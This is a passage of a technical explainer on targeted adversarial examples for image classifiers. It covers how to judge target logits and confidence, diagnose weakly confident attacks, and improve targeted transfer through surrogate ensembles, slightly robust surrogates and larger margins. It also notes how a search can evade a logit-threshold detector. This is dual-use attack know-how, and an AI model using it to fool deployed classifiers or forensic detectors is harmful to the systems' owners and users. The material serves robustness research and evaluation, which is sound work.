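The margin is also a poor measure for examples with two raised logits, because it is only as large as the gap between them. The target logit is more informative here, but Ozbulak and colleagues found that the average logit fell quite fast when a search raised several classes, and concluded that logits alone are not sufficient either.

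### Judging whether a target logit is high

On any classifier, a confidence of 0.9 means that the target class has nine times the probability of all the other classes combined, but a logit of 30 has no fixed meaning because different networks produce logits on different scales. In the 2019 follow-up, the logits of correctly classified images varied between datasets, between networks trained on the same dataset and between classes on the same network.

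Ozbulak and colleagues therefore proposed a separate threshold for each class, based on the logits of training images that the network classifies correctly:

threshold = Q₃ + k(Q₃ − Q₁)

A quarter of those images have a logit below Q₁, and three-quarters have one below Q₃. If Q₁ is 14 and Q₃ is 18 for "radio", then with k = 3 the threshold is 30, so a target logit of 100 is clearly abnormal and one of 25 is not.

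With k = 3, at most 0.07% of genuine images exceeded the threshold for their class on any of the five networks tested. Excluding every genuine image required a k of 3.9 on ResNet-50, 4.6 on VGG-16 and 4.9 on Inception v3. The calculation needs only one pass through the training set, so comparing a target logit with those of genuine images takes little compute.

The threshold is much weaker as a detector. The paper's coverage of 79% for ResNet-50 is the share of the logit range, from zero to the highest value any search reached, that lies above the threshold. The paper describes this as an approximate proportion of the adversarial examples detected, but a few extreme examples can stretch the range, and most examples may still fall below the threshold. Ozbulak and colleagues also acknowledge that a search can evade the test by capping the target logit. A logit below the threshold is therefore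 not evidence that an image is genuine, or that an adversarial example is weak.

### What to report beside confidence

The following examples are for a classifier with 1,000 classes. The target ranks first in every row, so the success rate is 100%.

| Target logit | Closest rival's logit | Other rivals' logits | Margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0.13 |
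| 20 | 19.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 299.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 4,000 | 50 | 0 | 3,950 | 1.00 |

The first two rows have the same margin but different confidence. The third and fourth rows differ only in their logits. The last two rows have the same confidence but very different margins and target logits.

Testers should report the target logit, the margin and the target's rank along with the confidence. They should compare the logit with those the same network gives for unaltered images of the target class. The margin grows with the scale of the logits, so comparing margins across networks also needs care. Rank doesn't depend on that scale, and it is the most useful of the three for failed attempts, where the margin is negative and the confidence is often close to zero.

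A mean confidence can hide how many images reached the target class and how many reached it confidently. A mean of 0.5 could come from images that are all near 0.5, or from equal numbers near 0 and 1. The mean also depends on whether it includes failed attempts. Reporting success rates at several minimum confidences avoids both problems, provided that each rate is a share of all attempts. For the Luxembourg gradient search, those rates would be 100% with no minimum and 54.9% with a minimum of 0.999.

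For very confident examples, the tester can calculate the total probability of the other classes by adding their probabilities instead of subtracting the target's from 1. If only one other class is close and the logit margin is 30, the subtraction gives exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, while the sum correctly gives about 10⁻¹³.

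## Why some targeted examples are classified with weak confidence

A target class can rank first with a confidence of only 0.3. This can happen because the search stopped too early, reached the limit on how much it could change the image, or got stuck at a local optimum. The search may also have raised the scores of other classes along with the target's. The model may give low confidence to every image, or something may have altered the image after the search. A tester can usually tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the confidence rises.

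### The search stopped at the boundary

Searches for the smallest change produce weak confidence because they end where the target class's logit is barely higher than the next-highest logit. Some fixed-limit searches, such as Constrained Gradient Descent, also stop as soon as the classifier picks the target class. In the ImageNet tests by Labib and colleagues, requiring a confidence of 0.90 added only a few steps to the search.

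The tester can check whether the search stopped too early by removing the stopping rule and continuing from the final image with the same loss and perturbation limit. If it did, the confidence should rise within a few steps. The tester may be able to tell from the log alone, because a search that stopped early has steps left over and usually has not reached its perturbation limit.

The tester may also have to change the loss. With κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's loss is flat once the image crosses the boundary into the target class, so running the attack longer only shrinks the perturbation, without raising confidence. Unless the tester raises κ or switches to cross-entropy, an attack that was stopped early will look like one that stalled.

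Stopping at the first success does not always leave the confidence weak. Robinson and Graham report no weakly confident results, and GoogLeNet was consistently less uncertain about their relabelled images than about real images of the same class. However, they ran some searches until the label changed and others to a chosen amount of distortion, and they do not separate the two when they describe confidence. Their result is therefore little evidence of how confident the classifier is about an image that has only just crossed the boundary.

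### The limit is too small

A search with a fixed limit ε can find the best image within that limit and still end with weak confidence in the target class. On the two-pixel classifier, for example, with a limit of 0.30 the target class can at best tie with another class.

Li and colleagues measured how confidence changes with ε on handwritten digits, using one-step untargeted examples. The average confidence in the top class fell as ε grew, then rose slightly near ε = 0.14. Their explanation is that small changes to the image mostly take probability away from the correct class, while larger ones add it to a wrong class.

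The two-pixel classifier behaves the same way. At limits of 0, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the confidence in its top class is 0.98, 0.63, 0.42 and 0.63. The first 0.63 is for the correct class and the second is for the target. Confidence in the target rises throughout, so it is the better quantity for a tester to plot against ε.

The obvious test is to repeat the search with a larger limit. But a larger limit can also help a search that was working badly, so it is worth checking first whether the search had used up the smaller one. Under an L-infinity limit, this sum gives the answer:

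R = Σ |gᵢ| · rᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for pixel value i, and rᵢ is how far that value can still move in the direction that lowers the loss. R is the most that the loss could still fall within the limit if it were linear. (Optimisation textbooks call it the Frank-Wolfe gap.)

Suppose a search on the two-pixel classifier has a limit of 0.35 but stops at (0.5, 0.5). The cross-entropy gradient there is (4.2, −5.8), and each pixel can still move by 0.05, so R is 0.05 × 4.2 + 0.05 × 5.8 = 0.50. Moving both pixels the remaining 0.05 lowers the loss by 0.40 and raises the confidence from 0.42 to 0.63. Neither pixel can then move further in the direction that lowers the loss, so R is zero.

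If R is close to zero and the confidence is weak, small moves within the limit no longer help. Either the limit is binding or the search is in a local minimum, and restarting the search can help show which. If R is large and the confidence has stopped rising, the search has stalled.

### The search stalled

Weng and colleagues observed that when the margin levels off under cross-entropy loss, the target's confidence is already close to 1. This is the best-known stall in targeted searches, and it matters for transfer to other models, but it cannot explain weak confidence. If a search gets stuck at a confidence of 0.3, there must be another cause.

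A targeted example may be classified with weak confidence because the step size was wrong or the search got stuck in a local minimum. The gradient can also point the search in the wrong direction, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a case of masking that depends on how the model was trained. Projected gradient descent (PGD) wrongly indicated very high robustness for networks trained on one-step adversarial examples with large random starts and label smoothing, which replaces training labels of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values. PGD worked as expected on networks trained on one-step examples without label smoothing, and on networks trained on PGD examples with or without it, so label smoothing alone did not cause the failure. The paper's remedy is to guide the search with gradient directions from a second model. Its results concern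 robustness to errors, so they are only indirect evidence about confidence in a chosen class.

A tester can check whether the search stalled by keeping the perturbation limit ε fixed and changing the loss, the step size or the starting point. If any change produces clearly higher confidence, the first search missed a better image within the limit. If none does, the limit becomes the more likely cause of the weak confidence, though every search could have missed the same better image.

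### Rival classes rose with the target

Raising the target class's logit often raises other classes' logits too. Weng and colleagues saw this happen as the search went on with the logit loss, which doesn't penalize increases in the other logits. They saw it even with cross-entropy in the first few steps.

The target's confidence can be greatly reduced if several other classes have logits close to its own. If each of these classes has a logit 1 below the target's and all remaining classes have negligible probability, the target has a confidence of 0.73 with one such class, 0.48 with three and 0.21 with ten. For example, if the target is a breed of dog and the attack also raises the logits of ten similar breeds to this level, the model can assign almost all the probability to dogs but only 21% to the target breed.

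In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence about which classes' scores may rise together. They attacked CIFAR-10 models that had been trained to resist perturbations, counting any wrong class as a success. Most errors were between a few pairs of classes, usually in both directions. Some pairs were similar objects, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. Others often share a background, such as planes and ships or deer and frogs. A tester looking for likely rivals should therefore consider classes with shared backgrounds as well as similar objects.

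To find the cause of weak confidence, a tester can compare the target logit with the logits that real images of the target class receive, then list the five classes with the highest logits. If the target logit is high but its margin over the next class is small, the logits of other classes have risen too. If the margin is small and the target logit is low, the search probably stopped early, stalled or reached its limit.

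The next step is to repeat the search at the same limit with a loss that also lowers the rival logits, such as the margin loss or the minimal difference loss. The margin should grow, even if the target logit ends up lower. Changing the loss can also improve a stalled search, so the tester needs to record the target logit beforehand.

It is unclear how often ordinary searches end with weak confidence. In Weng and colleagues' searches with the logit loss, the target class's lead over rival classes still grew on average. The examples that Ozbulak and colleagues held at a confidence of about 0.6 came from a search designed to raise two classes at once.

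### The model is hesitant on all images

A confidence of 0.5 in the target class is weak for a classifier that usually gives 0.99, but normal for one that usually gives 0.5. Dividing all the logits of the two-pixel classifier by 4 shows the difference:

| Image | Top class | Confidence, original logits | Confidence, logits divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source image (0.8, 0.2) | Class 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
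| Altered image (0.4, 0.8) | Class 2, the target | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The division changes neither the images nor the ranking of the classes. The altered image succeeds just as clearly in both cases, but the classifier's confidence looks weak in the second.

#### How training lowers confidence

Label smoothing has a similar effect. With a smoothing of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the training label is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, and it rises if the lead grows further, whereas ordinary cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

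Image mixing also softens the labels. Mixup blends two training images, and CutMix pastes part of one into the other. A picture that is 70% dog and 30% cat has a label of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat, so the network learns to split its probability between the two classes.

The ResNet-50 weights distributed with PyTorch, a widely used software library, changed in this way in 2021. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) gives both training recipes:

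| | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the training images | 90 | 600 |
| Label smoothing | None | 0.1 |
| Image mixing | None | Mixup and CutMix |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.1% | 80.9% |

In a forum post, *Significant Differences in the Confidence scores across IMAGENET1K_V1 and IMAGENET1K_V2 ResNet50*, one user compared the two sets of ResNet50 weights on a single unaltered image. Confidence in the top class was 99.8% with the older weights and 58.4% with the newer ones. One image cannot establish the average difference, but the drop is consistent with the newer training recipe, which should lower confidence.

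#### What calibration studies found

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps.

*Co-Mixup* (2021) reports that image mixing tends to make classifiers underconfident. Basic mixup increased the calibration error from 3.9% to 17.7% on CIFAR-100 but reduced it from 5.9% to 1.2% on ImageNet. These results are compatible because lowering an overconfident model's confidence improves its calibration until the confidence becomes too low. *On Mixup Training* (2019) similarly found that label smoothing reduced overconfidence in two ImageNet networks, including a ResNet-50.

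Underconfidence is common in newer models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet. The recent models were more accurate but consistently underconfident on ordinary images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an error of 3.8%. Dividing ConvNeXt's logits by a single well-chosen temperature reduced its error to 1.6%.

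Adversarially trained models can also have low confidence. Schwinn and colleagues examined 19 robust CIFAR-10 models, and 15 of them had an average confidence of 0.67. Two others never gave any class a probability above 0.51, so even ordinary test images would not meet a confidence threshold of 0.9 on those models.

A search can still find images that these models classify with high confidence. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) started from random noise and allowed any valid pixel values. After 100 steps, two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classified the resulting images with 100% confidence, and this worked for each of the ten classes. Weak confidence on a model of this kind may therefore come partly from the limit on how much the attack can change the image.

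#### Very high or low confidence can also weaken a search

Unusual confidence can interfere with the search itself. In Schwinn and colleagues' analysis, four of the 19 models seemed much more robust against standard cross-entropy searches than against stronger ones, by more than 7 percentage points. Two of the four were overconfident and two were underconfident. The researchers then ran Auto-PGD on each model with several losses, including a new one that rescales the logits and adds random noise to the outputs. These are the accuracies that the four models kept, so lower figures mean a stronger search:

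| Model | Cross-entropy loss | Margin loss | AutoAttack's ratio loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, with very large logits | 19.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Overconfident | 50.1% | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.9% |
| Underconfident, first model | 52.3% | 47.8% | 21.3% | 7.5% |
| Underconfident, second model | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.3% | 54.5% |

For the first underconfident model, rescaling the logits before softmax was enough to reduce accuracy from 52.3% to 18.3%. The researchers explain that when all the logits are close to zero, the loss hardly changes from one step to the next. Very large logits cause the rounding problem that Carlini and Wagner found with defensive distillation.

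Some evidence suggests a link between confidence and failed searches, but it is limited. Only four models stood out, the searches were untargeted, and two of the four also had unusual gradients. The second overconfident model hardly stands out in the table because the new loss gained only 2.3 points over cross-entropy on it.

These results complicate the argument Galloway and colleagues made in 2018 that an overconfident model is more likely to be vulnerable. A less confident model may be safer, but it can also look safer only because the search works badly on it. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) found that the one-step method succeeded less often on almost all of its models when they were trained with label smoothing, but a one-step search is too weak to show whether those models were safer or only looked safer.

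#### How to recognise a hesitant model

The tester measures the model's confidence on unaltered images that it classifies correctly, especially images of the target class. If these also score around 0.5, the model's usual confidence is enough to explain a similar score for the altered image. If they score 0.95, the altered image's low score has another cause.

Fitting a temperature to the unaltered images makes confidence easier to compare across models, but it does not make the confidence on an altered image a reliable probability. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped on ordinary images but made EVA's calibration worse on severely corrupted ones. Adversarial images are also unlike the images used to fit the temperature.

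### Do newer weights explain the 57.2% success rate?

In the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, the logit loss reached the target on only 57.2% of images, even with full access to ResNet-50. The newer weights plausibly explain part of this result. Wang and colleagues probably used them in their tests, because they recommend PyTorch's "DEFAULT" setting, which PyTorch describes as the best available weights.

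The review's untargeted results also fit this explanation. One-step examples made on ResNet-50 fooled that network 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6% of the time, although examples usually work best on the network used to make them. This reversal could occur if the ResNet-50 was trained with label smoothing, which tends to make the one-step method less successful.

Zhao and colleagues got much better results with the logit loss in tests that predate the newer weights. DenseNet-121 assigned the target class to 75.9% of the examples they made with it on ResNet-50. An example that works on a second network will nearly always work on the first, so their white-box rate was almost certainly above 57.2%. The two studies used different image sizes and may also have differed in the details of the search. Zhao and colleagues added momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing, while the review's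 default for new losses is momentum alone. Neither difference obviously explains so many white-box failures.

The weights cannot be the whole explanation, however. On the same ResNet-50 and with the same limit, Po+Trip reached the target on every image, and Clean Feature Mixup, which mixes in internal features from other images during the search, succeeded on 99.1%. The target classes are therefore still reachable with the newer weights, which at most make the network unusually hard to attack with certain losses.

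Low confidence alone would not have this effect either, because dividing every logit by the same number does not affect a search that takes signed steps with the logit loss. If the newer weights are responsible, they must have changed the gradient's direction as well as the size of the logits.

The logit loss ignores rival classes, but this may not explain the weak confidence. The method from Weng and colleagues did no better, at 56.5%, even though most versions of it lower the rival classes' logits. However, the review does not specify which version it used, and at a high temperature the method behaves almost exactly like the logit loss.

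The newer weights are therefore a likely contributor, but nobody has shown that they caused the low rate. PyTorch still offers both sets of weights, so a tester could find out by running the same code on each. The tester could also check the target logits of the failed images. High values would mean that the logits of other classes had risen too, while low values would suggest that the search had stalled.

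### The image changed after the search

The image that the model receives in the final test may differ from the one the search produced. Rounding, compression and resizing can all weaken a perturbation whose effect depends on exact pixel values and positions.

Rounding alone seldom explains a large drop in confidence at the usual limits. For example, the target's logit might be a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, each with a weight of size 0.01. Rounding moves each value by at most half a step of 1/255. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and change the logit by only about 0.004. The logit would fall by about 3 only if every error lowered it.

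If a perturbation changes each value of an already rounded source image by less than half a rounding step, saving the result restores the source image exactly. A tiny change in the logits can also move an image on the boundary out of the target class, but the classifier's confidence in that class will barely change.

Resizing is easier to overlook. PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 recipe resizes an image to 232 pixels and crops the central 224, while the older recipe resizes it to 256 first. If a tester saves an adversarial example at 224 by 224 pixels and then applies the standard preparation, the newer recipe enlarges it by about 4% and cuts 4 pixels from each side, and the older one enlarges it by about 14% and cuts 16. The example was found by a search that didn't include this enlargement or cropping.

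To find the cause, the tester measures the classifier's confidence in the target class directly after the search, after rounding, after saving and reloading the image, and after full preprocessing. The stage where the confidence drops is the one to fix. Published tests of saved or converted images mostly report whether the classifier still assigned the target class, so there are few figures for how much each stage usually lowers confidence.

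### A diagnostic order

No published study appears to have compared all six causes on the same images, so there are no reliable figures for how common each is. The tests below are ordered by how much work they take and how clearly their results can be interpreted. The first three need no new search.

| Order | Test | Result that identifies the cause | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score the image at every stage after the search | The confidence drops at one stage | The image was altered |
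| 2 | Score unaltered images, including some of the target class | They have low confidence too | The model is hesitant |
| 3 | Compare the target logit with real images and list the top five classes | The logit is high but the margin is small | Rivals rose |
| 4 | Continue without the stopping rule, using a loss that is not flat | The confidence rises within a few steps | The search stopped early |
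| 5 | Keep ε fixed and change the loss, step size or starting point | One of the changes raises the confidence | The search stalled |
| 6 | Raise ε | The confidence rises after the other tests found nothing | The limit was too small |

Raising ε comes last because it can increase the confidence whatever the cause. It gives a stalled search a larger region to explore, often with larger steps, and it can widen the target class's lead even on a model that has low confidence on all images. Causes can also occur together. An adversarially trained model may have low confidence on all images and also require a larger change than the limit allows, so a tester who finds one cause should correct it and then run the remaining tests.

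## Why the target class rarely carries over to other models

A surrogate model can assign an adversarial example to its target class with a confidence close to 1, but a victim model usually still classifies the example correctly or assigns it to a different wrong class.

### The 2016 finding

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran the first large test of targeted transfer on ImageNet in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and for each one they chose by hand a target class far in meaning from the true class. On each network they minimised cross-entropy loss for 100 steps with no limit on the perturbation. The typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value was about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than a limit of 16/255 would allow.

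The network used to make each example always assigned it the target class. The other four networks assigned the target class to between 0% and 4% of the examples, depending on the pair of networks. They misclassified 61% to 95% of untargeted examples with perturbations of about the same size.

Making the change larger did not help; at about 31 steps, the rates were between 0% and 5%. Counting the target anywhere in the top five predictions raised the best rate to only 10% (11% at the smaller size), so most failures were not near misses.

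Liu and colleagues then made each example on four networks at once and tested it on the fifth. The loss was minus the logarithm of the average probability that the four networks gave the target class. The perturbations were about as large as the bigger ones from single networks, so size does not explain the improvement:

| Victim | Best single surrogate | Four surrogates | Four surrogates, target in top five |
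|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 87% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 86% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 32% |

Each ResNet had two closely related models among its four surrogates, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had none. This probably explains much of the difference between the victim models.

The researchers also sent examples to Clarifai, a commercial image recognition service with its own set of labels. By their judgement, the service gave a label close to the target for 2% of the examples made on VGG-16 and 18% of those made on four networks. It gave labels unrelated to the true class for 57% of the VGG-16 examples and 76% of the four-network examples.

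### Why several surrogates help

The gradients of the five networks were almost at right angles to one another, so a small step that helps on one network has almost no effect on another. A simple linear example shows how an attacker can still find a useful direction by using several surrogates. Suppose each network's target logit responds to a shared pattern with strength 0.3 and to a pattern of its own with strength 0.95, and all these patterns are at right angles to one another.

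| Direction of a perturbation of length 1 | Rise in each surrogate's target logit | Rise in an unseen network's target logit |
|---|---|---|
| One network's gradient | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Sum of four networks' gradients | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| The shared pattern alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Adding the four gradients reinforces the pattern they share more than the private patterns, which each appear in only one gradient. This nearly doubles the effect on an unseen network but reduces the effect on each surrogate by almost half. The 2016 examples were similarly weaker on their surrogates, reaching the target on the four networks used to make them only 63% to 99% of the time.

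### Shared boundaries, different classes

To see why untargeted examples transfer so much better, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks gave to perturbed versions of one photograph of an anemone fish. The perturbations varied along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The boundary of the correct class was in nearly the same place for all five networks, so a perturbation that crossed it on one network often crossed it on the others. Just past the boundary in the gradient's direction, all three ResNets labeled the image "orange". Further out, the labels differed between networks, even among the ResNets.

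A count over the whole set supports the same conclusion as the single photograph, which is weak evidence on its own. Among untargeted examples made on VGG-16 that misled both networks in a pair, the two networks gave the same wrong class in 13% to 40% of cases. With 999 wrong classes to choose from, random answers would match about 0.1% of the time. The classes that lie beyond the two networks' decision boundaries therefore match far more often than chance would predict, but they usually differ.

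VGG-16 agreed with the other networks on 17% to 23% of these untargeted examples, but those networks assigned its targeted examples to the target class only 1% or 2% of the time. This is probably because an untargeted search tends to end in a nearby class, where networks agree most, while the hand-picked targets were far from the true class. Later tests by Zhao and colleagues fit this explanation, since targeted transfer fell steadily as the target class ranked lower for the source image.

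### Features that several models have learned

Shared decision boundaries describe the pattern, but they don't explain why models share some boundaries and not others. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to models learning similar fragile features from similar data. On this account, an untargeted example may transfer by disrupting almost any of the features that support the correct class. A targeted example is harder to transfer because it has to add features that also raise the victim model's score for the target class above its score for every other class.

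If this account is right, adversarial examples should stop transferring when models learn different features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) demonstrates this with specially constructed data. Two models trained on that data were both vulnerable to small perturbations, but to different ones, and fooling both models required combining the two.

The training objective can also limit which features models share. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks trained on labels with networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images. Fragile features that were useful under one kind of training were of little use under another, and adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained differently. The paper presents this as an objection to Ilyas and colleagues, but it undermines only their claim that fragile features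 are useful in general. The result is consistent with their explanation of transfer, which predicts poor transfer wherever the features differ.

#### Overfitting to the surrogate

A search can also overfit its surrogate by exploiting details that no other model has. Crawford and colleagues' tests on copies of one network suggest that this is common for very small perturbations but rare at 8/255, so overfitting cannot be the main obstacle at the usual limits.

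Results from speech recognition suggest that overfitting and a lack of shared features can both prevent transfer. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) altered recordings so that a speech recogniser would transcribe a chosen sentence. The altered recordings transferred much better when the search used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogate at each step and so makes it harder to rely on any one detail. Without dropout, the search worked faster on the surrogate, but the recordings no longer transferred. Even with dropout, recordings did not transfer between recognisers trained only on transcribed speech. Transfer also required both models to have first learned from large amounts of unlabelled audio, which the researchers think gives models more features in common. If image classifiers behave the same way, preventing overfitting helps only when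 the models share features.

### Surrogates with a little robustness

Adversarial training is a more direct test on images, because it changes which features the surrogate uses. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many fragile features are small parts of larger, recognisable patterns. A network can identify a dog by the texture of its nose, the edge of its ear or many other details, and two networks may use different ones. A slightly robust network must rely on larger patterns, which other networks are more likely to use too.

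They tested this by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 test images. For each one, they altered a different, randomly chosen image until its internal representation in a chosen network matched that of the original. The rebuilt image carried only the features that this network uses, so a second network could classify it correctly only if that network used similar features. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 58.3% of the rebuilt images correctly when another ordinary network had guided the rebuilding, 79.9% when the guide had been trained to resist perturbations with an L2 size of up to 1/16, and 56.3% when the guide had been trained to resist sizes up to 1.

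Targeted examples made with projected gradient descent on an ordinary surrogate were largely ineffective against other networks. Their success rose sharply when the surrogate was adversarially trained with a perturbation limit near 1/16, then fell for more robust surrogates. Untargeted transfer improved only slightly.

The same researchers repeated the experiment on ImageNet in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021). They used ResNet-50 surrogates, 1,000 images with random targets, 300 steps with the logit loss and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The columns give the largest L2 perturbation used to train the surrogate, and the figures are targeted success rates.

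| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, second version | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 perturbation of about 0.3 to reach even the easiest wrong class on an ordinary network, so a surrogate trained at 0.1 is hardly robust in any practical sense. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, which is very different from how the surrogate is trained. Its result therefore shows that different training objectives can reduce the overlap in features without removing it.

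Using a robust surrogate also reversed the usual ranking of losses. On VGG-16, the logit loss beat cross-entropy by 40.0% to 9.6% with an ordinary surrogate, but cross-entropy won by 69.3% to 62.4% with the surrogate trained at 1. With that robust surrogate, cross-entropy did better on seven of the eight convolutional victims. This may be because the target's probability rises more slowly on a robust surrogate, which delays the stall.

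Springer and colleagues measured the overlap in features by altering images until the surrogate's representation resembled that of a different photograph, then checking whether the victim also represented the two images similarly. On VGG-16, the average similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with one trained at a robustness level of 0.1, and 0.33 with one trained at 5. For ViT and CLIP, similarity peaked at a higher robustness level, as targeted transfer did. The scores are comparable only within one victim, since CLIP's was 0.53 with the ordinary surrogate even though almost no targeted examples transferred to it.

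Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary victims use, so the search leaves those features unchanged. In line with this, more robust surrogates worked better against adversarially trained victims, while ordinary surrogates failed against them. Targeted transfer rose and then fell as surrogate robustness increased, and this happened on so many victims that shared features are the best supported explanation of targeted transfer. However, all the ImageNet surrogates were ResNet-50s, so the most useful amount of robustness may differ for other architectures.

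### More specific goals

If the transfer of a target class depends on features that models share, a more demanding target should depend on more of those features and transfer less. Olivier and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by requiring the top k classes to appear in a chosen order. With k = 3, for example, a model might have to rank "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third for an image of an airplane. With the perturbation limited to 0.03, success on the surrogate stayed above 95% as k grew, but success on other models fell from over 30% at k = 1 to nearly 10%.

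The researchers say random guessing would score 10%. That is correct if the score counts each position separately, since guessing a whole ordered list of three classes would succeed only about 0.1% of the time. In that case, transfer had almost disappeared for the longest lists.

One weakness of the test is that longer lists also leave smaller gaps between neighbouring classes. Ten probabilities that add up to one must lie closer together than two, so a small difference between models can swap the order of neighbouring classes. Some of the decline may therefore come from these small gaps rather than from the number of features involved.

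### Whether a single image will transfer

Someone with only one attempt needs to know whether a particular image will work, not just the success rate over a set of images. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested how well this can be predicted when the tester knows everything about the victim except its weights. They trained one surrogate and 100 victims with the same design and training images, so that only the random starting weights differed. They made 100 examples from each source image and counted an example as targeted transfer if the victim gave it the same wrong class as the surrogate.

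| Images | Source images | Average share of victims making any error | Average share giving the surrogate's wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 8% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36% | 23% |

When a victim model misclassified an image on CIFAR-10, it predicted the same wrong class as the surrogate about 64% of the time. Agreement is easier there than on ImageNet because a CIFAR-10 image has only nine possible wrong classes. On digit images, the average targeted transfer rate was no higher than 60% for any source digit.

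Changing the surrogate's starting weights also changed which examples worked. The researchers made matching examples on two CIFAR-10 surrogates with different starting weights, and the targeted results agreed in 82% of cases. Most of that agreement came from examples that transferred to no victim, and excluding them lowered agreement to 14%.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting whether a single example will transfer is practically impossible, and that attackers who cannot risk a failure can therefore make little use of transfer. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because their search moves along the surrogate's boundary. The resulting examples barely reach the wrong class and are among the least likely to transfer. Their results also show that the source image helps predict transfer. On digits, the untargeted transfer rates of examples from the same source image had an average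 standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all examples. A tester who knows how the victim was trained could train a few similar networks and use them to find source images whose examples are likely to transfer, though this would give only a probability of success.

### Does a larger margin on the surrogate help?

An example with a larger margin lies further inside the surrogate's target region, so it should survive larger differences between the two models' boundaries. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, tested this on networks that detect edited images. They altered 500 edited patches until the detector classified each one as unedited by a required margin, which they call confidence.

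These are the results for Carlini and Wagner's search. BSnet and BC+net are small networks designed for image forensics, and VGGnet is a version of VGG-16. The typical change is in steps of 1/255, converted from the paper's average signal-to-noise ratios.

| Edit to detect | Surrogate and victim | Required margin | Transfer rate | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median filtering (a kind of smoothing) | VGGnet to BSnet | 0 | 8.4% | 0.09 |
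| | | 12 | 50.6% | 0.5 |
| | | 13 | 91.2% | 1.0 |
| Median filtering | BSnet to BC+net | 0 | 0.2% | 0.06 |
| | | 100 | 83.6% | 1.4 |
| Resizing | BSnet to BC+net | 0 | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| | | 80 | 85.2% | 2.8 |
| | | 100 | 80.4% | 5.1 |
| Resizing | BSnet to BC+net, trained on different photographs | 0 | 0.8% | 0.06 |
| | | 400 | 17.0% | 5.3 |

Median filtering gave similar results with three other searches. Across both pairs in the table, transfer was 0–27% with no required margin and rose to 84–97% with the largest. The useful margin depends heavily on the surrogate, since raising it from 12 to 13 on VGGnet had a larger effect than raising it from 80 to 100 on BSnet.

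A larger margin did not always help. For resizing, at most about 20% of the examples made on BC+net transferred to BSnet, even though examples made on BSnet transferred well to BC+net. Li, Tondi and colleagues attribute this to BC+net's near-zero gradient. From BSnet to BC+net, transfer fell slightly at the largest margin. They suggest that some of these images had moved so far that they crossed BC+net's boundary a second time and returned to the correct class. When the two networks were also trained on different photographs, the best of the four searches reached only 40% transfer on resizing.

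These experiments provide only limited evidence about targeted transfer. A detector with two classes has only one wrong answer, so every error counts as the target class. This removes the hardest part of the problem, which is making another model choose a particular wrong class. The larger margins also came with perturbations 10 to 100 times as large, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of margin from the effect of perturbation size.

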